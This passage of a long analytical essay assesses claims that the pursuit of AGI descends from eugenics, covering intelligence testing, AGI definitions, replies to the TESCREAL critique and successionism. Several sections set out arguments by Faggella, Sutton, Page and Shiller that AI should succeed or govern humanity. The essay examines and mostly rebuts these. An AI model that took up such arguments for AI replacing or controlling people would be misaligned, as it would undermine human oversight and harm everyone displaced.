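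The evidence connecting transhumanists to AI companies is much stronger. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected a roundabout connection and was surprised to find a direct one in Goertzel. He co-edited a 2007 book that made the term "artificial general intelligence" widely known, and he hoped to create "transhuman" AGI. Shane Legg, who suggested the term to him, later co-founded DeepMind, the first large company with AGI as its explicit goal. Peter Thiel and Elon Musk were early investors, and Thiel met DeepMind's founders through a conference on the singularity. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a rival. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, which received hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud.

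Yet the ambition to build a machine with human abilities is older than this network. Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines could think, and the scientists who proposed the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 hoped to make a machine simulate every feature of intelligence. Gebru says there have always been eugenicist undertones in AI, but she found no direct link in the case of John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers. She also says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's models, did not belong to the bundle for most of their careers. Transhumanists supplied money, companies and a name for the goal, but the goal itself and most of the science came from others.

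### What the two movements believed

The clearest case of a shared idea comes from Bostrom. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, he listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that humanity gradually becomes less intelligent because less intelligent people have more children. Galton's generation had the same fear and gave it as their main reason for eugenics. Bostrom did not propose to control anyone's reproduction, and he thought evolution was too slow for the problem to matter because genetic engineering or other technology would arrive first. Still, this idea is distinctive of the eugenicists and more specific than a general wish for cleverer people, and it appeared in an early text of the movement that later became longtermism.

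Torres argues that the pursuit of AGI also inherited the hope of going beyond humanity from eugenics. Some eugenicists asked why, if selective breeding could produce the best possible human beings, anyone should stop there instead of creating a superior species. Haldane and Bernal hoped for this in the 1920s. Torres develops this argument in the 2025 essay on "digital eugenics".

Transhumanists who want parents to be free to choose their children's genes are eugenicists only in the broad sense, and they generally accept this description or call their view "liberal eugenics". Building AGI is further removed from eugenics because it does not affect who is born. Some people may see AGI as one way to improve humanity and favor using every possible means to do so, while others may want it to write software and have no opinion about heredity. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide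 to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", a commercial ambition that requires no theory of human improvement.

### Intelligence testing and the "general" in AGI

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, make a related argument that does not depend on Huxley. They trace the idea of general intelligence to early intelligence tests, and those tests to eugenics. Bender (2026) calls human intelligence an ill-defined concept based on "race science" and on the idea that one number can represent a person's abilities.

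In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He explained this with a general factor, now called *g*, plus a separate ability for each test. In modern form, the theory writes a person's score on test *i* as

score = λᵢ × *g* + sᵢ

where λᵢ, the loading, measures how strongly the test depends on *g*, and sᵢ is everything specific to that test. With standardised scores, the theory predicts that the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test 0.5, their scores should correlate at 0.4.

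Louis Thurstone proposed a rival account in 1938, with seven primary abilities such as verbal fluency and spatial visualisation. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), a hierarchy can reconcile the two accounts, with general ability at the top and more specific abilities below it, as John Carroll proposed in 1993. The correlations do not show what causes them. A general factor could be a single power of the mind, or could appear because good schools and good health improve many separate abilities at once. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known criticism of *g* in 1981, accusing its supporters of treating a statistical result as a thing inside the head.

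Eugenicists used intelligence tests. Alfred Binet designed the first practical one in France in 1905 to find children who needed extra help at school, and he did not think it measured a fixed, inborn quality. Henry Goddard brought it to the United States and used it to identify the "feeble-minded". Virginia sterilised Carrie Buck, whose test score put her mental age at nine, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Buck v. Bell*.

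This history concerns differences between people, whereas "general" in AGI usually means that one system can do many kinds of task. That meaning would make sense even if *g* did not exist. A Swiss army knife, for example, is a general tool, but nobody needs a single number for its quality. The two meanings become linked when AI researchers borrow a measure from psychology to track progress.

### The "Sparks" paper and a newer definition

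In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI. The paper took its definition of intelligence from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", an editorial by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson that 52 researchers signed and the *Wall Street Journal* printed in December 1994. The editorial defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly.

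Gottfredson wrote the editorial during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that treated IQ as a major cause of success in life and suggested that genes might partly explain differences in average scores between racial groups. Her definition mentions neither race nor heredity, but she goes on to describe differences in average IQ between racial groups, and says that most experts think environment contributes to them and that genes could too.

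Bender and Hanna recalled the episode in December 2025 on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Hanna said that the Microsoft paper had referred to the editorial until Bender objected on social media, and that Gottfredson had taken money from the Pioneer Fund, an American foundation set up in 1937 with eugenic aims. On this account, the authors removed the reference, which withdrew their apparent endorsement of the editorial but did not affect their experiments, which tested GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, programming, law and other subjects.

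Bender thinks the authors "didn't read the second page" of the editorial. If she is right, they needed a respectable-looking definition and used one that was easy to find, so the episode is poor evidence that they had inherited eugenic beliefs. It does show how easily people outside psychology can pick up the field's controversies when they borrow its terms.

The podcast was mainly about a newer definition of AGI by a large group that included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Bengio and Tegmark. They define AGI as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and score AI systems on ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, each worth up to 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. The ten abilities come from a psychological theory named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and Carroll. Bender remarked, "Scratch an AGI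 definition, find a eugenicist". Hanna, who had looked up Cattell and Carroll, reported that Cattell's critics accuse him of eugenics, that he thanked white supremacists in the preface to a book, and that Carroll signed the 1994 editorial.

Bender and Hanna say the objection would stand even if Cattell and Carroll had held no such views, because ranking minds is itself a eugenicist project. This goes too far, since a neurologist who tests a patient's memory after a stroke also scores the patient, and does so to help. Eugenicists did harm by treating scores as a measure of people's worth and of their right to have children. Giving GPT-5 a score of 57 percent doesn't rank people, although using a "well-educated adult" as the standard does raise the question of whose education counts.

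Bender's technical objection is better. Psychologists spent decades checking what their tests measure in people, and anyone who uses those tests on machines has to repeat the checking, because the tests may measure something different there. A person who recalls a long list of numbers probably has a good memory, but a language model may have the list in its input.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* applied psychologists' methods to AI models and found that models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, and that larger models tend to have more general ability. This resembles Spearman's finding, but the cause could be quite different, since a larger model has usually also learned from more text on every subject. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, criticizes the assumption that all intelligences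 fit on one line from low to high. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion" need that assumption because they treat intelligence as a single quantity that grows over time. A system that beats every mathematician but fails at tasks a child can do has no obvious place on the line. This criticism does not depend on what Spearman and Cattell believed about eugenics.

### Prejudice and harm

Gebru and Torres think the prejudices of first-wave eugenics pervade the TESCREAL movements. In the most notorious example, a 1996 message to an Extropian mailing list, Bostrom asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. Torres also says that several leading longtermists have cited Murray with approval, and that the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, defended infanticide for some disabled babies in a 1980s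 book. Jaiswal also points to the movements' preoccupation with IQ, which the paper traces to the first eugenicists.

These examples show that some influential people have held such views, but not how common the views are, because Torres went looking for the worst statements, and anyone who did the same in another large movement would find some. To show that the prejudices are pervasive, a critic would need to survey members and compare them with, for example, other engineers or other philosophers.

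The harm to workers and users is better documented, but its connection to eugenics is looser. Gebru points to Kenyan workers who filtered violent and abusive text for ChatGPT, one of whom said he lost his family because of five months of this work. She also mentions people whom the police falsely accused because of face recognition errors. A company might cause either harm because it wants cheap labour and quick sales, without believing that some human beings are better than others. Face recognition is also designed for a defined task rather than general intelligence.

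Gebru answers that the ideology makes such harm easier to excuse. A billionaire who believes he is saving all future generations can regard discrimination in his own factory as minor. This is plausible, and it resembles the eugenicists' habit of sacrificing living people for the good of the race. But it is a claim about how people behave, so critics who make it would have to show that companies with grand beliefs about the future treat workers worse than companies without them.

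Other writers see eugenics in how people use AI. Just Tech's *Disabling Intelligences*, a review of a book by the scholar Rua Williams, describes generative AI for writing as a force for conformity with eugenic logic behind it. On this analogy, a tool that makes everyone write alike treats unusual ways of writing as defects to remove. The analogy claims only that the two share a wrong, so it doesn't require any connection between the tool's makers and eugenicists. However, pressure to write like everyone else is a much less severe harm than sterilisation.

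### The replies

The sociologist James Hughes, who runs the transhumanist Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, after Gebru and Torres had begun using the acronym in public but before they published the paper. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. For example, an Extropian who wants no government limits on technology would disagree with a longtermist who wants a treaty against AGI. They also defended a left-wing tradition of thinking about the technological future.

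Transhumanism does have a left-wing tradition, which includes the Marxists Haldane and Bernal. This answers the suggestion that transhumanism is a creed for billionaires, but it is a weak reply to the charge of eugenics. Eugenics also had left-wing supporters, and Haldane's plans for selected embryos are among the best evidence for Gebru and Torres's claim.

The longest reply is Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan first concedes that the acronym can help an outsider see assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. Yet both assume that there is nothing unique about human minds, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread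 to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose disagreements would look to a medieval peasant like a dispute within a single ideology, liberal democracy.

Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone who takes part. An effective altruist may worry about AI but reject transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Treating the ideologies as one "profoundly dangerous" doctrine makes each person answerable for everyone else's opinions.

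Brennan also denies that the movements put their most alarming ideas into practice. Torres criticises Yudkowsky for preferring the torture of one person to an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan answers that moral philosophers routinely discuss repugnant cases like this to test their principles, and that nobody can put dust in that many eyes. Effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion, though Brennan admits that none of them can explain exactly when to do so. In practice, their large donors fund work that helps people alive today as well as work on the distant future, and the conduct Torres reports is mostly raising money, advising governments and talking to journalists.

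Brennan then criticizes Torres, who has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and ending economic growth. Brennan points out that half of all children used to die before age 15 and that many disabled people would die without modern technology. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI but condemns Yudkowsky for accepting the threat of force to enforce one. Brennan thinks no one could enforce a moratorium without some such threat.

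Much of this is convincing as a defence of effective altruism, but Brennan does not discuss eugenics or respond to the points about Huxley, the Eugenics Society and Bostrom's remarks about dysgenics. Torres's views on economic growth have no bearing on whether transhumanism came from eugenicists.

### How Gebru and Torres deal with the disagreements

Gebru and Torres anticipated part of Brennan's objection. They acknowledge that people working on AGI may not know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone who wants AGI subscribes to them. But they claim that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI, as nationalism can drive a war in which many of the soldiers are not nationalists. They also justify grouping the ideologies under a single acronym by pointing to the overlap in the people involved. Bostrom, for example, was an Extropian, a transhumanist and a founder of longtermism,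 and his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Gebru and Torres respond to the objection that many of the people they name want AGI stopped by arguing that hope and fear of AGI are two sides of the same coin. In the 2023 conversation, Torres says the accelerationists and the "doomers" want the same future of space colonies and immortality, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Torres's Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces both camps to common origins. Its evidence includes Andreessen's Twitter profile, where he described himself for a time as a TESCREAList. Gebru adds that fear has repeatedly led to new AI companies. Musk helped found OpenAI after warning about DeepMind, and in 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development and launched another company, xAI.

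This answer works for Musk, and for Yudkowsky to the extent that he would one day welcome a safe superintelligence. It works less well for people whose only connection to the bundle is fear of AI. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes a tweet in which Gebru said that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle because he had written about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. In the conversation with Torres, she said he had not belonged to it before. If worrying about the technology he helped create is enough to place a computer scientist in a bundle descended from eugenics, his membership tells us little about his views on human improvement.

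This difficulty grew with the campaign against superintelligence. Bender and Hanna count Tegmark as part of the TESCREAL world, though he cites the rejection of human cloning and "improved" clones as a model for rejecting superintelligence. In May 2026, on another episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they criticised Senator Sanders for holding an event with Tegmark and other people who warn of extinction, and Hanna was disappointed to see him "going deeper and deeper into the doomer space". Yet Sanders wants to outlaw the technology that, on their account, eugenic thinking produced. They argue that talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful than it is and distracts from present harms. That is a serious disagreement about priorities, but it has no bearing on whether the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics.

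A speaker who joined Torres on Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* rejected the charge that the critics in the *First Monday* issue oppose all technology, denying that they were Luddites who wanted to live in the woods. The speaker said that companies decide every day not to build things, and that governments license cars without abolishing them. This defense fits the paper, which asks for AI with defined uses, but not Torres's separate call to halt innovation, which Brennan was right to challenge.

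### Whether the origin matters

Proving that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics would not settle whether AGI is a good goal. To judge a belief true or false by its origin is to commit the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes). Transhumanists can ask for the same fairness that people already show to the statistical methods of Pearson and Fisher, who were both eugenicists.

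A belief's origin can still be a reason to re-examine it when little else supports it. Jaiswal objects to the hope that a superintelligence would end hunger or stop climate change, because she thinks these problems do not persist simply for lack of intelligence. Eugenicists made a similar mistake when they blamed poverty on poor heredity and overlooked wages and schools. If AI developers cannot say why more intelligence would solve a political problem, an inherited habit of overrating intelligence is one possible explanation for their belief that it would. Critics still have to answer any reasons the developers do give, whoever first held the belief.

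*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) shows how much of Gebru and Torres's practical advice can be supported without their historical argument. The paper cites them but bases its case on six "traps" for researchers that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the false impression that everyone agrees on the goal when they mean different things by "AGI". The paper recommends that researchers set specific goals, pursue several approaches and include more kinds of people in choosing the goals.

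The argument about testing also does not depend on Huxley. A hospital can test a program that reads chest X-rays on thousands of scans with known diagnoses, but no set of tests covers every use of a system that answers any question. Defenders of general-purpose AI can reply that an ordinary computer has no defined use either, and that regulators manage by setting rules for particular uses, such as flying aircraft. That reply becomes weaker as AI systems choose more of their own steps, because regulators can no longer list the uses in advance.

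## The claim that replacing humans with AI repeats the aim of eugenics

Torres's July 2025 essay on "digital eugenics" compares the aims of twentieth-century eugenicists with those of some technologists today. The eugenicists wanted certain groups, such as white people or the "Aryan race", to dominate other human beings. Torres says that some people in the AI industry want a new kind of being to supplant the human species altogether. The view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity is called successionism.

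Eugenicists and successionists both judge one kind of being better than another and want it to prevail. This similarity alone does not show that replacing humanity would be wrong for the same reason as eugenics. Torres also has to say what made eugenics wrong and show that successionism has the same fault. It also matters who holds the view, because Torres applies the label to people who want quite different things.

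### Thiel, Altman and two kinds of extinction

Torres begins with a *New York Times* interview of the investor Peter Thiel by the columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat said that some people in AI hope to create a successor species or merge with machines, and asked whether Thiel "would prefer the human race to endure". Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know, and said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes. He then said he wanted technology to make people immortal and let them change their whole bodies, hearts and minds.

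Thiel's hesitation is weak evidence, because someone who hopes that people will change almost beyond recognition has an honest reason to wonder whether the result would still be the human race. Later in the interview, Thiel said he would rather have his body than be a program that simulated him, and Torres accepts that Thiel does not seem to want AI to replace people. The introduction to an interview with Torres from that November, *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (2025), does not distinguish between changing people and replacing them. It names Thiel and Elon Musk in describing a worldview in which digital beings replace humans.

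Sam Altman of OpenAI hopes to have his mind uploaded to a computer, and he signed up with a startup called Nectome to have his brain preserved for that purpose. Torres argues that the upload would not be Altman, because a program can be copied. If two copies were both Altman, deleting one while the other kept running would make him both dead and alive. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci therefore regards uploading as an expensive form of suicide.

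Other philosophers disagree. Derek Parfit argued that if a person split into two, what matters in survival, the continuity of memory and character, could be preserved without strict identity. But even if Torres and Pigliucci are right, people who upload themselves would be making a fatal mistake, like someone who drinks poison believing it is medicine. They would not be trying to end humanity, so Altman's plans for his brain are poor evidence that he wants to replace anyone else.

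Torres is more persuasive about the ambiguity of "humanity" and "extinction". Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who counts posthuman descendants as part of "humanity" can promise to prevent human extinction and mean only the final kind. If all humans died next year and a civilisation of conscious machines carried on, that person could say that humanity had survived. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and few readers would think that "humanity" there includes machines.

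### What successionists say

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is the most explicit of the people Torres quotes. In June 2025 he held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion on AI as a "worthy successor" to humanity. He says researchers from all the top Western laboratories came. He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, control the government and determine the future of life. He thinks creating one should ultimately be the only moral aim of AGI. His guests may have come out of curiosity, so their attendance does not show how many agree with him.

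The idea of AI succeeding humans dates back to at least 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in a book. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it.

Torres also quotes Google co-founder Larry Page as saying that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The wording is Max Tegmark's, from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, where he summarises Page's side of an argument with Musk. Page accused Musk in that argument of speciesism, a prejudice in favour of one's own species.

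Torres objects that successionists rank machines above people. Page could make a similar objection to anyone who puts humans first, on the grounds that they rank minds by what they are made of. This objection assumes that the machines would have feelings or interests. If they had none, refusing to build them would not wrong them. Even if they had some, it would not follow that they had a right to exist before anyone had made them, let alone a right to replace existing people.

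The philosopher Derek Shiller offers a proper argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The Earth's resources are limited.
2. Resources that could keep human beings alive may one day support artificial creatures more effectively.
3. When that happens, the kindest choice is to have artificial children instead of natural ones.
4. So people should "engineer our extinction" and leave the planet's resources to creatures with better lives.

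Shiller's conclusion is the closest of these views to eugenics because it is about which children people should have. John Harris and Julian Savulescu argue for a duty to have the best possible child, and Shiller in effect extends that duty to children who are not human. Robert Sparrow's point that such a duty invites people to persuade others applies here too. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Vox that he already meets AI workers who think it unethical to have a "bio baby".

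The weak point in Shiller's argument is the third step. It treats a life mainly as a quantity of well-being, so that a better life can make up for the loss of another. Someone who thinks people have reasons to care about their own children and traditions can accept the first two steps and still oppose replacing humanity with something happier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the most doubtful example on Torres's list. He said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun. Philosophers use such hypothetical trades to find out what someone values most. In practice, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want to halt the race to superintelligence because they expect it to kill everyone. Torres replies in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that Yudkowsky and Soares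 want superintelligence as soon as possible, provided that people can control it, and hope it will "fill the stars with fun and wonder". This is a fair correction to anyone who thinks the two men oppose superintelligence forever, but people can hope for remarkable descendants without wanting to get rid of living humans.

Torres concludes that successionism is closer to the mainstream than to the fringe because some of the most powerful people in Silicon Valley accept it. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, calls AI successionists "a small group". Neither gives a number, and Torres's estimate depends on counting people like Altman and Yudkowsky as successionists. Even a small group can matter a great deal if it includes a founder of Google. Measuring support for the view properly would require asking a random sample of AI researchers whether they would accept the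 end of the human species if AI carried on, and whether they are working towards it.

### Whether the charge fits Amodei

Nine months before Torres's essay, the writer Benjamin Riley applied the phrase "digital eugenics" to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics* (2024). Riley mocks Amodei's proposal to study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task benefits from more intelligence. He answers a passage that lists "constraints from humans" among the things that slow progress with a song lyric about how unreliable people are. He also ridicules Amodei's speculation that AI systems might one day give people resources based on what the systems judge worth rewarding.

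Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Riley criticises, describes what powerful AI could do for people, such as curing most diseases and raising incomes in poor countries. Amodei thinks mind uploading is probably possible but leaves it aside as too far off, and he complains that talk of uploaded minds makes people take the subject less seriously. The human constraints that Riley mocks include the need to avoid breaking laws or harming people. Amodei calls some of these constraints inefficient, but says that an AI with the right values would not want to break laws or harm people. The text does not support the charge of "digital eugenics" if that means Amodei wants to replace humanity.

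The comparison fits better if eugenics is defined broadly. Amodei expects improved embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease and probably most mental illness. He also lists "low-functioning autism" and intellectual disabilities, along with depression and addiction, among problems that give people a very low quality of life. Many disabled people would dispute that description of their lives, and officials once used a similar one to justify sterilisation. He discusses addressing intellectual disability by reshaping the adult brain, not by selecting embryos, although screening for genetic disease would also detect some of its causes.

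Amodei acknowledges that many genes contribute to mental illness, and that parents who select against it might therefore also select against good traits without knowing it. He expects screening for complex traits to be controversial, but guesses that most people would support it for severe mental illness.

In one passage, Amodei fears that the people "least able to make good decisions" will refuse the technologies that could improve their decisions, and will fall so far behind that they become an underclass. This resembles the eugenic worry of Galton's generation about what less capable people would do if left alone. But Galton's followers wanted such people to have fewer children, whereas Amodei wants to offer them help and says it would be wrong to coerce them. He calls his aim "biological freedom", in which everyone can choose what to become. This is close to liberal eugenics and open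 to the same objections, though those objections apply just as much to fertility clinics that have nothing to do with AI.

In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) also argues from biography, calling Amodei a "TESCREAList" based on a *New York Times* profile. The profile describes his involvement in effective altruism and an evening in 2007 when he enthused to a friend about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The same book persuaded Torres to embrace the singularity, and Torres later worked as Kurzweil's research assistant before rejecting his ideas. Since two readers of the book came to such different views, Amodei's own writing is better evidence of what he wants.

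In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes AI as a "rite of passage" and doubts that our institutions are mature enough for the power humanity is about to receive. Torres might ask whether "humanity" here includes machines. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, at least, the people who benefit are biological humans, who get cancer and draw Social Security.

### Hughes turns Agar's argument on AI

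James Hughes, the transhumanist who co-wrote the 2023 reply to Gebru and Torres, rejects successionism, although he defends human enhancement and has argued for more than thirty years that moral concern should extend beyond human beings. Nicholas Agar, who had defended liberal eugenics, argued against radical enhancement in his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, where Hughes was one of four transhumanists whose views he disputed. Hughes still thinks Agar's argument is wrong about enhanced people, but he now thinks it is right about superintelligent AI.

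Agar reasons roughly like this:

1. What people value depends on the kind of creature they are.
2. So they have no reason to want abilities and experiences that would turn them into something else.
3. Radically enhanced beings would come to see their own interests as separate from those of ordinary people.
4. Ordinary people could not understand these beings, and would live under their power even if the beings meant well.
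5. Nobody has a duty to create beings that would replace or govern them, so people should act together to prevent it.

Nick Bostrom challenged the second step in an earlier exchange. Replying in IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, he argued that even if value depends on what human beings are disposed to want, some things could be good for people although they would have to become posthuman to enjoy or fully understand them. Agar objected that dogs have a far better sense of smell than people do, yet nobody thinks people should therefore adopt dogs' values. Bostrom conceded that something is not valuable just because some possible posthuman would value it, since posthumans can be wrong too.

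Bostrom's concession is a problem for Faggella, because if a superior mind can be wrong about what is valuable, its intelligence alone does not justify letting it control the government. Faggella also requires the successor he proposes to have great moral value, but people would have to judge whether it did, and Agar's fourth step is that they could not understand such a successor.

Hughes thinks Agar's fears apply much more to machines than to enhanced people. People have already adopted eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants without splitting into separate species. A woman with a neural prosthesis for dementia would still be someone's daughter and still vote. Enhanced people would also arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate. Superintelligent machines, he says, are arriving all at once, and even their creators cannot see how they work. Machine minds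 could differ from one another far more than mammal minds do, so he expects only some of them to be fit for citizenship.

He therefore proposes what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machines. Democratic states would decide whether to allow AI systems with a will of their own, and would extend legal rights to them gradually as they earned people's trust. Hughes would admit any being, human or not, willing to live with others in rough equality under moral rules both sides could understand. This lets him answer Page's accusation of speciesism, since he can exclude machines that mean to take over without believing that machines are inferior.

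Hughes's contrast between gradual enhancement and sudden AI is weaker. Small enhancements could add up over centuries until no *Homo sapiens* remained, without anyone dying early. Torres would call that terminal extinction, but Hughes considers the boundary between human and posthuman arbitrary. AI could also take over gradually, as companies and governments handed it one decision after another. Hughes calls billionaires the dangerous posthumans of today, which suggests he cares most about whether ordinary people can hold the powerful to account.

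Hughes welcomes posthumans but wants to keep machines from taking over. He is a counterexample to any claim that transhumanism leads to successionism, so Torres cannot infer that someone who is enthusiastic about enhancement would accept replacement by AI.

### Designed children and designed machines

While Agar worries about the people who would have to live with superior beings, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried about the beings themselves. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, he objected to parents choosing a child's genetic traits, even if the parents chose freely and the child was healthy.

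Habermas thought that people can see their lives as their own partly because nobody decided in advance what they would be like. Parents also shape children by bringing them up, but a child can argue with an upbringing and eventually reject it, which isn't possible with a genetic choice made before the child existed. A boy whose parents selected him for musical talent may prefer football, but he still has the genes they chose. The child can never make such a choice for the parents, and Habermas feared that this imbalance would stop them from regarding each other as equals. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

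Critics answer that nobody chooses their own genes, and that leaving those genes to chance is no more respectful of a child than letting a parent choose them. They add that genes for musical talent do not force anyone to practise the piano, so a designed child can rebel like any other.

In training a model, AI companies influence much more than its talents, including how it talks, what it refuses to do and what it appears to want. Whether Habermas's objection applies to them depends first on whether the model is a person. If an AI system has no experiences and no life of its own, its makers do not wrong it by designing its character, just as a novelist wrongs nobody by giving a character a bad temper.

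If some future AI were a person, however, its makers would have influenced its wishes as well as its abilities, and could have made it want to be exactly as it was. Its agreement to being made that way would then prove very little, yet Habermas relies on agreement when he allows parents to prevent disease. The makers could also retrain the AI whenever they disliked what it had become, whereas parents cannot keep changing a child's genes.

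One part of the objection would not carry over to AI. Parents can leave a child's genes to chance, but an AI's makers have to choose what to train it on and what to reward. At most, they could leave it able to question and change what they gave it. But Hughes wants machine minds to have values that people can understand and trust, and a machine free to revise its values would be harder to trust.

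This choice is especially serious for successionists, because if an artificial successor governed the future and kept its values, a small group of engineers would have fixed the character of every later generation. Eugenicists were similarly confident in their own taste. Hermann Muller, for example, chose Lenin as a man worth breeding from, and few people today would agree.

### Ranking, consent and who is harmed

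Eugenics and successionism are most alike in how they rank beings. Nautilus' *The Return of a Discredited Pseudoscience* (2026) traces eugenics to the mistaken idea that nature intends some "right" combination of genes. The view that Tegmark attributes to Page contains a similar mistake, since evolution has no goal and being its next step does not make something desirable. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the ranking more generally, arguing that talk of "superhuman" AI implicitly erases what is most important about being human.

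But ranking alone does not make a view eugenic. Saying that a computer plays better chess than any person ranks them without harming anyone. Eugenicists used their rankings to decide who should have children, and Shiller's argument does the same with well-being as the standard. Faggella would use his ranking to decide who governs, which is a different use but also a dangerous one.

The obvious reply to Torres is that no AI company selects people for sterilisation or death. This reply is correct if eugenics is defined narrowly, as requiring force, but it leaves open whether successionists could ever replace humanity by consent. Shiller's artificial children could replace humanity peacefully if everyone chose to have them, but a few thousand couples who refused could keep the species going. Successionists would then have to accept failure or pressure those couples.

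Developers could build a superintelligence that took control without anyone else's consent, and states that sterilised people did not let them decide either. But lack of consent is not unique to eugenics. A government that starts a nuclear war does not ask its victims, and nobody would call the war eugenic for that reason.

The victims would also be different. Officials sterilised people they considered inferior, and most supporters of the policy could expect to be safe from it. AI that replaced all humans would also replace the engineers who built it. This would be a far greater harm than eugenics, but it would not single out the poor or the disabled. Uploading could change that if it preserved a person and only the rich could afford it. The rich would then survive the end of the species while everyone else disappeared, which would resemble eugenics much more closely.

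Many AI developers also reject the idea of replacing humans. Amodei writes about curing people, and in Tegmark's account Musk took humanity's side against Page. Their intentions matter because Torres's claim is about aims. A company that wanted to cure cancer and accidentally built a machine that killed everyone would have been terribly reckless, but it would not have shared the aim of eugenics. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse the companies of that recklessness, and their accusation does not depend on anyone wanting humanity to end.

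## How similar analogies were used in earlier technology controversies

Biologists faced much the same charge of recklessness in the 1970s, when they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some critics compared them to the physicists who had built the atomic bomb. Opponents of test-tube babies, cloning and genetically modified food drew comparisons with *Brave New World*, Hitler and Frankenstein's monster. We can now check most of these comparisons against what happened.

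### Gene splicing and the atomic bomb

Critics compared genetics to nuclear physics before gene splicing existed. In *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, Brandt (2025) describes West German critics in the 1960s who called molecular genetics a "twin" of nuclear physics. Some likened deciphering the genetic code to splitting the atom because, they argued, scientists in both cases had broken into a nucleus without knowing enough about the possible consequences.

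American biologists soon applied the comparison to themselves. Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro, whose group at Harvard isolated the first bacterial gene in 1969, feared that the state would misuse genetic engineering on people. They thought molecular biologists would soon be "regretful Oppenheimers", after the physicist who led the design of the atomic bomb. At a federal advisory council's meeting in 1970, experts said that DNA research was where atomic energy had been in about 1920. This version was less accusatory, because in 1920 people still had plenty of time to decide what to do about atomic energy.

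In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to the DNA of a monkey tumour virus. The next year other Californian scientists put recombined DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Nobody could predict how such organisms would behave. According to *Trust in Science*, researchers worried most about organisms carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, or DNA from viruses that could cause cancer.

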